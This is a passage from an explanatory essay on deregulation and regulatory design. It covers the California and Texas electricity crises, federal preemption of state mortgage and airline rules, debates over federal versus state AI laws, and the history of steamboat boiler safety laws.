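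Defenders of the 2018 law reply that the old rules would not have saved the bank. Customers tried to withdraw about 85 percent of its deposits in two days, far more than any liquidity rule prepares a bank to pay. The annual stress test might not have caught the problem either, because the Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall. Michelle Bowman, another member of the Federal Reserve's board, blamed the failure on management and supervision rather than the law. Randal Quarles, who had led the 2019 changes, rejected the claim that those changes had made examiners timid.

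The defenders are probably right that the old rules could not have stopped the run once it began. Whether those rules would have prevented the run depends on how the bank and its examiners would have responded to earlier warnings, and the examiners' record is discouraging. They noticed weaknesses in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

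## Why did freed electricity markets fail in California and Texas?

California freed the wholesale price of electricity in 1998 but froze the price that most households paid. When supplies tightened in 2000, a few power companies could charge far more than their costs, and the utilities that bought from them ran out of money. In Texas, many power plants failed during a freeze in February 2021 because the official advice to prepare for cold weather had never become a binding rule.

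Until the 1990s, a typical American utility owned both the power plants and the wires, and state regulators set its prices. As many as 24 states then opened at least part of the business to competition. This change, called restructuring, let the owners of power plants compete to sell electricity but kept the wires regulated, because they are still a natural monopoly.

### What makes electricity different?

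Demand for electricity is hard to forecast, power plants can't produce beyond their capacity, and storage has historically been too expensive to use on a large scale. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, adds that demand barely responds to price. Few customers pay a rate that changes by the hour, so when the wholesale price jumps on a hot afternoon, almost nobody turns down the air conditioning.

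A shortage also affects everyone on the network, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If supply falls too far behind, generators disconnect automatically to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse and can black out the whole grid. To prevent that, grid operators cut off some customers.

These conditions can give a fairly small company market power. Suppose a region needs 40 gigawatts on a hot afternoon (one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). One firm owns 5 gigawatts of power plants and its rivals own 38. The region has more than enough plants, and the firm owns less than 12 percent of the capacity. But the rivals can't supply the last 2 gigawatts, so the firm can charge whatever it likes for them.

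Suppose every plant spends $50 to generate a megawatt-hour, roughly what an American home uses in a month. Many electricity auctions pay every seller the price of the highest accepted offer. If the firm offers all its power at $50, it makes no profit. If it offers only 2 gigawatts, at $500, it makes a profit of $900,000 an hour while most of its plants sit idle. Buyers pay $20 million for the hour's electricity instead of $2 million. The rivals also collect $500 per megawatt-hour, even though they have no agreement with the firm.

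If customers used 5 percent less, demand would fall to 38 gigawatts and the firm would lose its power to raise the price. The firm would also have little reason to raise the price if it had already sold 4 gigawatts at a fixed price. If it then produced only 2, it would have to buy the other 2 at $500 to meet its commitment. Rose notes that such advance contracts restrict market power when companies sell much of their electricity through them. California's rules discouraged both these contracts and cuts in customers' electricity use.

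### California in 2000 and 2001

In the mid-1990s, Californians paid more for electricity than people in neighboring states, and the West had about 20 percent more generating capacity than it needed. Legislators expected competition among power plants to lower prices, according to *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis*, a Congressional Budget Office study (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001). A 1996 law required the state's three large private utilities to sell half of their fossil-fuel plants, and they eventually sold all of them.

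The utilities then had to buy most of their power through auctions, generally no more than a day ahead. With few exceptions, state regulators prohibited or discouraged long-term contracts, according to *Restructured Electricity Markets* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The law also froze retail prices for up to four years at 10 percent below their old level. Legislators expected wholesale prices to stay well below the frozen retail prices, so the utilities could use the difference to recover the cost of past investments.

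The plan worked for two years, when wholesale electricity averaged about $33 per megawatt-hour and the frozen retail price was about $65. Then a dry winter reduced hydroelectric power from the Pacific Northwest, hot weather led the Southwest to use more of its own electricity, and natural gas became more expensive. By June 2000 the utilities were paying more for power than they could charge for it. The wholesale price peaked at an average of $317 in December.

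San Diego's utility had already recovered its old investments, so its customers paid the market price, which in June 2000 was three times what it had been the previous summer. They used somewhat less electricity in response, but in September the state froze their rates too. Over the summer, the grid operator also lowered its limit on wholesale prices from $750 to $250. The lower limit did little good, partly because it applied only in California and sellers could sometimes get higher prices in other states.

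The grid operator ordered rolling blackouts in January and March 2001, although Californians usually need much less electricity in those months than in summer. The blackouts happened partly because some generators withdrew supplies when they doubted the utilities could pay. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the three utilities, declared bankruptcy in April.

The state had meanwhile begun buying power itself, authorizing $13 billion in bonds and signing contracts lasting as long as 20 years. In June the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) limited wholesale electricity prices across the West. Prices fell that month, though mild weather, new power plants and conservation also helped. By July the market price was far below what the state had committed to pay.

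### How much of the increase came from market power?

Electricity would have become expensive in 2000 even in a perfectly competitive market. To measure the effect of market power, *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) estimated what prices would have been in such a market.

The old regulatory system had left detailed technical data on California's power plants, so the economists could calculate what each one cost to run. For every hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they worked out which plants a competitive market would have used, starting with the cheapest and allowing for random breakdowns. The competitive price was the running cost of the most expensive plant needed that hour. If the actual price was higher, they attributed the difference to market power.

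California's wholesale electricity spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. Higher production costs explain 21 percent of the increase. Another 20 percent went to the owners of plants that were cheaper to run, such as hydroelectric dams. They would have earned more in a competitive market too, because costly gas plants set the price for everyone. The remaining 59 percent came from market power.

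This method also counts confusion and bad judgment as market power, so 59 percent could be too high. But the estimated margins were close to zero from December to April in both winters, when spare capacity was plentiful. If the economists had overlooked a major cost of running the plants, prices should have looked too high in those months too. GAO also found evidence of market power but could not separate its effect from that of scarcity. It lacked the company records needed to judge the trading strategies of Enron, an energy company whose methods had just become public.

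For a given level of demand on their plants, sellers' ability to raise prices had not changed much since 1998, but in 2000 there were far more hours in which buyers couldn't do without them. Total demand in late summer was only 6 percent higher than in 1999, but imports fell by almost half, so fossil-fuel plants inside California had to produce about 76 percent more.

Market power cost buyers an extra $4.4 billion that summer, most of which went to sellers as profit. Only about $350 million was wasted by running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle. But the overpayments helped bankrupt a utility, and the blackouts that followed were a loss to everyone.

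### Did California deregulate too much or too little?

Many economists blame the design of California's plan rather than competition. Farmer and colleagues wrote that deregulation had not failed in California because "it was never achieved." According to NBER's *California's Failed Electric Power Industry Reforms*, the economist Paul Joskow blamed how the state carried out its reforms, along with bad luck and ineffective government responses. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) notes that no other electricity reform had combined free wholesale prices and fixed retail prices with complete reliance on short-term buying.

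They are right about the contracts. The limits on long-term buying were themselves a regulation, and lifting them would have protected the utilities and given generators less reason to withhold power. In June 1999, a year before the crisis, a committee that monitored the market recommended loosening them. Sweeney points out in a Hoover Institution account that most other western utilities had long-term contracts for most of their power.

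Freeing retail prices would have been harder, though it would have given customers a reason to use less electricity. Farmer and colleagues think even a drop in use as small as San Diego's could have prevented some of the disruption. But San Diego's free prices lasted only about a year before the state gave in to pressure to freeze them. Households also can't tell from a monthly bill which hours are expensive.

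Los Angeles and Sacramento, whose public utilities had stayed outside the plan, had fewer problems than the rest of the state, so further deregulation was not the only way to avoid the crisis. Farmer and colleagues themselves conclude that wholesale prices were probably higher than they would have been under traditional regulation or fuller deregulation.

### How Texas ignored its warnings

Texas opened most of its retail market to competition in 2002 without copying California's combination of rules. Its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs markets for electricity and for short-term reserves. It has no capacity market, which would pay plant owners for committing in advance to have enough plants available. Instead, very high prices during shortages are supposed to reward owners whose plants keep running.

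In 1989, before Texas deregulated its electricity market, a freeze knocked out many power plants and forced rolling blackouts. The state's utility commission recommended better protection against cold but did not require it, and over time plant owners stopped following the advice. In February 2011, another freeze left about a third of ERCOT's generating fleet unavailable at the worst point. ERCOT cut power to 3.2 million customers in rolling blackouts that lasted a little over seven hours in all.

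FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, jointly ran the federal investigation. Their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) found that many of the generators that failed in 1989 had failed again. It recommended measures such as insulation, wind barriers and heating for exposed pipes, and concluded that in many cases the repairs would not be unduly expensive. According to Power Magazine, the investigators also found that no state, regional or national standard required power plants to prepare for winter.

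That remained largely true for the next ten years. Texas regulators proposed collecting more detailed information about emergency plans, but according to The Flaw's *The Blind Eye Blizzard*, the state never adequately turned the recommendations into rules. Utility Dive reported that Richard Glick, FERC's chair in 2021, said little had happened in response to the 2011 report.

### February 2021

Early on February 15, 2021, with temperatures far below normal across Texas, power plants began failing faster than ERCOT could replace their output. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) reports that the grid's frequency, which drops when demand exceeds supply, stayed below a critical level for more than four minutes before operators cut off enough customers to raise it. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, about 17 gigawatts of power plants could have disconnected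 automatically, which might have blacked out the entire ERCOT grid.

For the next two days, an average of 34 gigawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half the highest winter demand ERCOT had ever recorded. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. The blackouts also worsened the fuel shortage, because some gas wells and pipeline equipment run on electricity. FERC (2021) attributes 21.5 percent of the fall in gas production to power losses, whether from the deliberate blackouts or storm damage.

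The official death toll reached 246, according to The Texas Tribune (2022). Insurance Journal (2022) reports that 161 died of hypothermia and 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning. Another 25 died because existing illnesses worsened, for instance when they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen. Some of the deaths would have happened without any blackout, including 22 on dangerous roads. But the official count may also be missing many deaths. In May 2021, when it stood at 151, BuzzFeed estimated the true number was four or five times higher.

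Across Texas and the neighboring states, freezing equipment caused 44 percent of the power plant failures and fuel problems caused 31 percent. Four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures within the plants' own stated limits. FERC estimated that protecting four kinds of component could have reduced the outages in ERCOT by 67 percent.

### Was competition to blame?

Regulated monopolies also lost power in freezing weather. In 2011, El Paso Electric and Arizona's Salt River Project, which owned both power plants and wires and lay outside ERCOT, had to cut off customers. In 2021, 15 percent of generating units in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid north of Texas where most utilities are still traditional monopolies, had no winter plan, compared with 7 percent in ERCOT.

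The Southwest Power Pool and its neighbor to the east had much shorter blackouts than Texas, largely because they could import power from states with milder weather. Those imports reached nearly 13 gigawatts. ERCOT can import only a little more than 1 gigawatt because Texas has kept its grid mostly separate from the rest of the country, which also keeps its wholesale prices outside federal control. This isolation explains more of the difference than competition does.

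Still, the high prices meant to keep plants running did not work well enough. By 2021 the price could reach $9,000 per megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt plant that ran for 70 hours at that price would have taken in $315 million, enough to pay for extensive insulation. One problem is that prices rise that high only when many other plants fail. If every owner had prepared, there might have been no shortage, and so no high prices to cover the expense of preparing.

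Plant failures also created an externality. When a plant freezes, its owner loses sales but doesn't pay for burst pipes or deaths in unheated homes. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the total damage to the Texas economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

A binding standard can require plant owners to prepare without controlling their prices. S&P Global (2021) reports that FERC approved such a standard in August 2021, requiring generators to carry out cold-weather plans that include freeze protection. NERC was already working on it when the storm hit, following a recommendation after a 2018 freeze. Unlike the risk of a nuclear meltdown, ERCOT's weakness had already shown itself, in the blackouts of 1989 and 2011. Texas had enough evidence to act, and competition didn't prevent it from requiring winter protection.

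### Did customers gain in the markets that kept working?

Many restructured markets had no comparable crisis. *Drawing Lessons from the California Power Crisis*, published in *Resources* in 2001, concluded that restructuring had gone reasonably well elsewhere, most notably in Pennsylvania.

Wholesale markets also reduced the cost of producing electricity. Before them, a utility might run an expensive plant while a neighbor's cheaper one stood idle. Cicala (2017), in *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in U.S. Electricity Generation*, compared areas that adopted markets at different times between 1999 and 2012. Electricity trade between areas rose by 10 percent, and the savings from it rose by 20 percent. A simpler calculation in the Cato Institute's *Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation* gives an increase in savings above 30 percent, but changes in fuel prices could distort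 it.

It is much less clear whether customers received these savings. In Texas, household prices rose after competition began in 2002 and peaked in 2006. AIER, a free-market think tank, describes a study by Peter Hartley, Kenneth Medlock and Olivera Jankovska that adjusted for wages and the wholesale price of electricity. With those adjustments, prices fell in all five competitive areas they examined. This is good evidence about the companies that sell electricity to households, but weaker evidence about power plants, because adjusting for the wholesale price removes any effect that plant owners' market power had on it. The study came out before the 2021 blackout, so it does not include the blackout's cost.

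*Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (MacKay and Mercadal, 2022) examined wholesale prices from 1994 to 2016 by matching utilities in restructured states with similar ones in states that kept traditional regulation. Generating costs fell in the restructured states, consistent with what other economists found at nuclear plants. But the markup, the gap between the retail price and the cost of generating one more unit, grew by $15 per megawatt-hour between 2000 and 2016, equal to 19 percent of the 1999 price. Part of the $15 is cost savings that customers never received, and the rest is an increase in what they paid.

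About $9 of the increase came from the wholesale market. MacKay and Mercadal attribute it to market power, partly because markups grew more in states with fewer potential competitors. Few new companies entered the market despite high profits. Many utilities that had formally separated from their power plants also kept buying from them through a shared parent company, which delayed real competition for years.

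An older explanation is the price of natural gas. A regulated price reflects the average cost of all of a utility's plants, while a market price follows the cost of the last plant needed to meet demand, which often burns gas. When gas prices rose in the 2000s, market prices would have risen more than regulated ones even with perfect competition. MacKay and Mercadal reply that gas became cheaper in the second half of the period they studied, and the gap between prices and costs still widened.

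James Bushnell, one of the economists who measured market power in California, offers a different objection. Knowledge Problem's *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* reports his observation that California's prices are high for many reasons and that, excluding California, prices in restructured states have risen about as much as elsewhere. That weakens the claim that restructuring made electricity more expensive. But if prices in the restructured states rose that much while generating costs fell, customers still received little of the savings.

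## What happened when federal law overrode state rules?

In 1978 Congress stopped states from controlling air fares and routes, which helped create a national airline market. In 2004 a federal regulator freed national banks from state laws against abusive mortgages, and those banks then made riskier loans. Competition among airlines and a federal safety agency still protected passengers, but the federal law on abusive mortgages covered almost no loans.

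Lawyers call it preemption when federal law overrides state law. A federal floor lets states add stricter rules, and a federal ceiling does not. Suppose federal law caps a loan fee at 8 percent and one state caps it at 5 percent. Lenders in that state can charge at most 5 percent if the federal law is a floor, but 8 percent if it is a ceiling. Replacing the floor with a ceiling therefore deregulates lending in that state, even though Congress hasn't repealed anything or raised the federal cap. A ceiling can also tighten the rules in states that had weaker ones or none.

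### A national market for air travel

Congress put air safety under federal control two decades before it deregulated fares. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) recounts that several fatal crashes in the 1950s involved military and civilian planes flying under separate rules. Congress responded in 1958 with a single federal system for the airspace. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 then barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services."

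Without that ban, states could have brought back some of the controls Congress was removing. A flight from Houston to Dallas stays inside Texas, but many of its passengers may be connecting to Boston or Chicago. If Texas had fixed the fare or the schedule, it would have disrupted the airline's whole network. Congress applied the same reasoning to trucking in 1994, when it barred states from regulating trucking companies' prices, routes and services but let them keep regulating truck safety.

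One drawback of the ban on state airline rules was that it left misleading fare ads to the federal Department of Transportation. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban stopped state attorneys general from enforcing their own guidelines on fare advertising. Exclusive federal control of air safety has a similar drawback. Foreign regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, but no American state had the power to do so.

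### How national banks escaped state lending laws

A 1994 federal law restricted the terms of mortgages with very high rates or fees, but its thresholds were so high that it covered only about 1 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit). North Carolina passed a stricter law in 1999, and by January 2007 twenty states and the District of Columbia had strong laws. Many of these laws limited prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) or required lenders to check that a borrower could repay.

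Prepayment penalties made other risky terms profitable. A lender might offer a low "teaser" interest rate for two years and plan to earn its money after the rate rose. If the borrower could then refinance without paying a penalty, the plan would fail. The state laws also had a drawback. Some studies found that lenders made fewer subprime loans where the rules were strict, and some of the people who went without loans could presumably have repaid them.

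In early 2004, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them and their subsidiaries from most state laws on mortgage terms. It argued that those laws interfered with powers that federal law gave the banks. Independent mortgage companies still had to follow state laws, but they could avoid them by selling themselves to a national bank. State-chartered banks could switch to a national charter, as JPMorgan Chase and HSBC did that year.

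The OCC had a financial interest in attracting banks because it is funded by fees from those it supervises. But research published in 2012 found that federal supervisors downgraded banks' ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did, so the OCC was not simply the more lenient regulator.

### Did the banks make riskier loans?

The exemption freed some lenders but left their competitors bound by state law, so economists could compare the two groups. *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015) used records of nearly 7 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2005. It used difference-in-differences, as Hausman did for nuclear reactors, to measure how national banks' lending in states with strict laws changed relative to that of other lenders in the same county and month.

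After the exemption, national banks became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty. This was a large change, since about 32 percent of loans had one. The penalties also lasted four months longer. But the banks became less likely to make interest-only loans, which the state laws had not restricted. This suggests the banks were responding to the exemption rather than taking more risk of every kind.

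The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The average credit score of national banks' borrowers fell by 41 points relative to other lenders in the same states. When the economists also used states without strict laws as a comparison, the drop was only about 10 points. The estimated effect on prepayment penalties also shrank but remained substantial. The economists estimate that the national banks' response explains only about 10 percent of the increased use of such terms.

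### Did more borrowers default?

*The Preemption Effect* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2010) followed 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006. It counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. It compared national banks with independent mortgage companies, in states with and without strict laws.

The clearest result is for fixed-rate refinancing. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 percent lower in states with strict laws than in other states. Afterward they were only 14 percent lower, so the relative odds had risen by about 32 percent. The same measure rose by roughly 10 percent for independent companies, which state law still covered. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 leaves an increase of about 20 percent, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the exemption. About 12 percent of these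 loans defaulted overall, and a 20 percent increase in the odds would raise that rate to about 14 percent.

The other kinds of loan showed little or no effect. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the estimated increase was about 1 percent for loans made in 2004 and zero for later ones. For loans to buy a home, national banks did about as well as the independent companies or slightly better. Ding and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that preemption "consistently" raised the risk of default. They suggest that preemption had less effect on purchase loans because state laws restricted those loans less. That doesn't explain the weak result for adjustable-rate refinancing, where more than a quarter of borrowers defaulted.

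The sample also leaves out loans that had ended before December 2006 and loans that lenders kept instead of selling to investors. National banks' loans were less likely to default than those of the independent companies throughout the period, so the exemption did not make national banks the worst lenders in the market.

### The effect on competitors

After national banks gained an exemption from state lending laws, New Century, a large subprime lender that went bankrupt in 2007, warned investors that the exemption might help those banks take some of its market share. A lender facing that competition could focus on safer borrowers or look for risky terms that state law still allowed.

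Di Maggio and colleagues find that many chose the second option. In counties where national banks had been strong, the share of adjustable-rate loans made by other lenders rose by about 6 percentage points. So did the share of loans that let borrowers put off repaying principal, sometimes with payments too small to cover the interest. These lenders didn't add prepayment penalties, which state law still restricted for them. Where national banks had a small share of the market, their competitors' lending mostly didn't change. The riskier loans in the more competitive counties were about 5 percent more likely to default. *Partial deregulation and competition* (2019), the published version of the study, adds that these lenders attracted borrowers with teaser rates.

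Ding and colleagues used independent companies to estimate what would have happened to defaults without the exemption. If the exemption led those companies to make worse loans too, comparing national banks with them would understate the damage.

The exemption also looked successful at first. *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust* (Di Maggio and Kermani, 2016) estimates that it raised annual lending by 11 percent from 2004 to 2006. House prices grew faster, and employment rose by 2.2 percent in businesses that depend on local demand, such as shops and restaurants. Late payments fell during the boom and rose in the bust, so a review in 2006 would not have shown the increase.

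The Dodd–Frank Act partly reversed the exemption in 2010. National banks' subsidiaries lost it entirely, and the banks kept a narrower version that lets them ignore a state consumer law if it discriminates against them or significantly interferes with their powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court was still explaining how judges should apply that test. Dodd–Frank also required lenders nationwide to check borrowers' ability to repay and limited prepayment penalties, much as some states had done years earlier. The act generally set a federal minimum and let states protect consumers further, as Ding and colleagues had recommended.

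### Between a floor and a ceiling

Congress has sometimes combined a national standard with a limited role for the states. California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case. When New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own rules, the companies asked for a national standard. In 1967 Congress overrode state emission rules but let California seek permission for stricter ones. Ten years later Congress let other states copy California's rules.

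Carmakers therefore faced at most two sets of rules, and one state, California, could still try something stricter. But California needed federal permission, and in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked that permission for three of the state's vehicle rules. California sued.

Congress took a different approach to nutrition labels, adopting demanding national rules that states could enforce but not change. In the late 1980s, food manufacturers had worried that many states would require different labels, while state officials had feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Under the national rules, a manufacturer could print one label for the whole country, and shoppers didn't have to rely on a single federal agency to check it.

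Congress was less careful with genetically modified food. Vermont's labeling law took effect in July 2016, and within a month Congress replaced it with a much weaker national standard. The state rules ended immediately, but federal labels did not become mandatory until 2022. The delay probably did little harm, because experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk. A similar gap would matter much more if the state law had been preventing serious injuries.

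### Does Congress usually provide a replacement?

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress overrides state rules on a new technology, it typically replaces them with a federal rule. Their history covers selected technologies, including aircraft, nuclear power and medicines, and doesn't count every preemption law, so it can't show how often Congress has overridden state rules without replacing them.

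Some financial laws were clear exceptions. The 1980 law that began freeing deposit rates also overrode state limits on mortgage interest, unless a state opted out, and set no federal limit. The 2000 law that left most privately traded derivatives unregulated also exempted them from state gambling laws. Even the 1978 airline law replaced state control of fares with competition rather than a federal fare rule. That worked because airlines could compete on price, but competition among mortgage lenders did not protect borrowers from bad loans in the same way.

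The Constitution puts some limits on Congress's power to override state rules without replacing them. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the Supreme Court has held that Congress can't simply forbid states to pass laws on a subject, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. But in the 2018 sports betting case where it explained this, the Court treated the airline law as valid because that law gave airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. Congress might therefore be able to meet the requirement with a law that imposed very few duties.

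An agency created the 2004 mortgage exemption, so it isn't a counterexample to a claim about Congress. But it shows why the existence of a federal rule is a poor test. Federal law already restricted abusive mortgages, and federal examiners could issue guidelines and orders. But the guidelines were not binding, and the binding restrictions applied to almost none of the loans that the state laws had covered.

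### Should AI have one rulebook?

Technology companies and their supporters argue that fifty conflicting rulebooks would slow American AI development. This argument is strongest for rules about how companies build general-purpose models. A mortgage lender can offer different terms in Ohio and Georgia, and lenders already kept tables of what each state allowed. An AI developer, by contrast, spends heavily on one model and offers it everywhere. If one large state required changes to the model itself, the developer might have to make them nationwide, including for people who can't vote in that state.

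To justify a ceiling on these grounds, the industry would have to show that state laws conflict, or that complying with all of them costs more than the protection is worth. The number of laws is weak evidence for either claim. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen regulated AI in political advertising. Only Colorado had passed a broad law with extensive duties for developers, and it had postponed the law's start.

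Laws can differ without conflicting. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. A company can obey both laws by reporting within 72 hours. The laws would conflict if one state required a safety measure that the other prohibited.

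A single federal rulebook could also be stricter than the state laws it replaced. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, which critics say have slowed innovation far more than safety requires. A company might reasonably prefer several modest state laws to one federal agency that could delay every new model.

States argue that they can respond to new harms faster than Congress. North Carolina restricted abusive mortgages eleven years before Dodd–Frank, and many states acted against AI-generated sexual images before Congress passed its own law in 2025. Differences among states also provide evidence about the effects of regulation. Cheap flights within California and Texas helped show that federal control was keeping fares too high, and economists could measure the effects of the 2004 exemption because it did not cover every lender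 or change the law in every state. If Congress barred all state rules on AI development at once, their effects would be much harder to measure.

But a fast response is useful only if the harm is real and the law reduces it. Vermont acted quickly on genetically modified food, where there was little danger to prevent. The case for state lending laws is stronger, because Ding and colleagues later associated them with 43 percent fewer prepayment penalties. To make an equally strong case on AI, states would need similar evidence that their laws change what developers do and reduce harm. They would also need experts who can assess the most capable models. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the federal government is better placed to hire them, especially to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

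Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest that federal rules could cover model development while states regulated many uses of models, such as in housing and insurance. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 divides authority in a similar way. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports an AI safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft described in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) would go further by letting the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws.

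Both drafts include federal duties, unlike a proposal the Senate rejected in July 2025, which would have blocked most state AI laws without replacing them. Either draft's effect would depend partly on when its duties began. If a three-year ban on state rules started immediately but an agency took two years to write the federal ones, no binding federal rules would replace the state ones for the first two years.

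## Are technologies that began without rules a better comparison for AI?

Early steamboats are in some ways a better guide to AI safety than airlines are, because Congress had to create their safety inspections from nothing. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people before an 1852 law made explosions much rarer. The commercial internet is closer to most everyday uses of AI. It grew quickly under light rules, though nobody has shown how much of the growth those rules caused. Some of its harms took many years to appear.

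One weakness of the comparison with airlines and railroads is that American regulators never set the price of a chatbot or decided which companies could build one. Leaving AI alone therefore isn't deregulation, because AI has no equivalent of the old fare controls to remove. A light touch can only avoid the cost of rules that don't exist yet, which is much harder to measure than the cost of existing rules.

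The starting point also matters for safety. When Congress deregulated air fares, the FAA was already certifying planes, and when utilities sold their reactors, federal inspectors already worked at every plant. A government that does not regulate a new technology has no such safety oversight to keep.

The record of past deregulation still applies in part, because a company can harm bystanders whether or not a government once set its prices. For example, the 2000 derivatives law mainly prevented new rules rather than repealing old ones, and AIG still needed a rescue.

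Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) describes a government's starting point for a new technology as a choice between letting people innovate freely and making them get permission first, with many options in between. Steamboats and the internet both began with people largely free to innovate.

### Bursting boilers

Robert Fulton's steamboat *Clermont* made its first trip up the Hudson in 1807. Steamboats soon carried much of the trade on the Mississippi and its tributaries, and their boilers often exploded. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that about 3,270 people died between 1816 and 1848.

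Engineers could build boilers long before they understood why some of them burst. One cause on steamboats was that the pumps feeding water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. The fires kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. A popular but mistaken theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited.

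In 1830 the federal government paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate why steamboat boilers exploded. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several theories, including the theory that hydrogen caused the explosions. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

Alabama had already begun requiring inspections in 1826, and several other states had followed. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state. A boat going from Pittsburgh to New Orleans passed through the waters of ten states.

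On April 25, 1838, the steamboat *Moselle*, which held the speed record between Cincinnati and St. Louis, had just left a Cincinnati dock when all four of its boilers exploded. About 150 people died or went missing. Congress passed the first federal steamboat safety law that July.

### Why the 1838 law failed

The law required steamboat owners to have their boilers inspected every six months. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, who collected $5 from the owner for each certificate. Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, explains why this worked badly. The law didn't define a safe boiler, and the judges knew little about steam engines. Because steamboats traveled long distances, owners could often choose the most lenient inspector along the route, and inspectors competed for the fees. The agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008 had a similar incentive to be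 lenient.

Congress also relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and officers whose carelessness killed someone faced manslaughter charges. But many owners had too little money to pay damages, so few victims sued. Federal prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first decade and won nine convictions. Six of those convicted later escaped some or all of their punishment. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions, which left them with little reason to demand safer boilers.

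Some of the law's few specific requirements were mistakes. Crews had to open the safety valves whenever a boat stopped, which may sometimes have caused an explosion. Boats also had to use iron rods or chains instead of ropes to control their rudders, which made steering so hard that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

Langlois and colleagues looked for an effect of the 1838 law on explosions and deaths and found none.

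### What the 1852 law added

Congress passed a much longer law in August 1852, a month after the *Henry Clay* was wrecked while racing a rival on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people. A Senate committee had recommended many of the law's technical provisions twelve years earlier, though *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey 2026), a student article on lessons for AI, portrays the law as a hasty reaction to the disaster.

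The most important addition was probably a pressure test. Each year inspectors filled a boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the permitted working level, so a boiler allowed to run at 100 pounds per square inch had to withstand 150. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or crack instead of exploding. Inspectors could use the test to find a dangerous boiler even if nobody knew why it was weak.

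The law also changed who did the inspecting. Inspectors now earned a salary, and owners' fees went to the Treasury. They could arrive without notice, and an owner who disliked a repair order couldn't ask inspectors in another district to change it. They also licensed engineers and pilots and could revoke those licenses. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to write further rules.

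Official reports counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the law and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it, a fall of 80 percent. Mashaw warns that the first figure came from newspapers, which exaggerated. In the late 1850s, newspapers reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. If the earlier count was also double the true number, deaths still fell by about 60 percent.

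Steamboat safety had been improving long before 1852. In Langlois and colleagues' data, the number of explosions per mile traveled by passengers and crew fell by more than 80 percent between the late 1820s and about 1850, largely because of better pumps and boilers. Deaths from explosions still rose, from about 30 in 1825 to 240 in 1852, because travel grew about fortyfold over that period.

To separate the law's effect from this trend, Langlois and colleagues used the years before 1852 to predict later explosion rates. From 1853 to 1860, the actual rate averaged about 63 percent below the prediction. The gap shrank from 77 percent in 1853 to 42 percent by 1860, which suggests that part of the law's effect was to speed up improvements that would have come later anyway.

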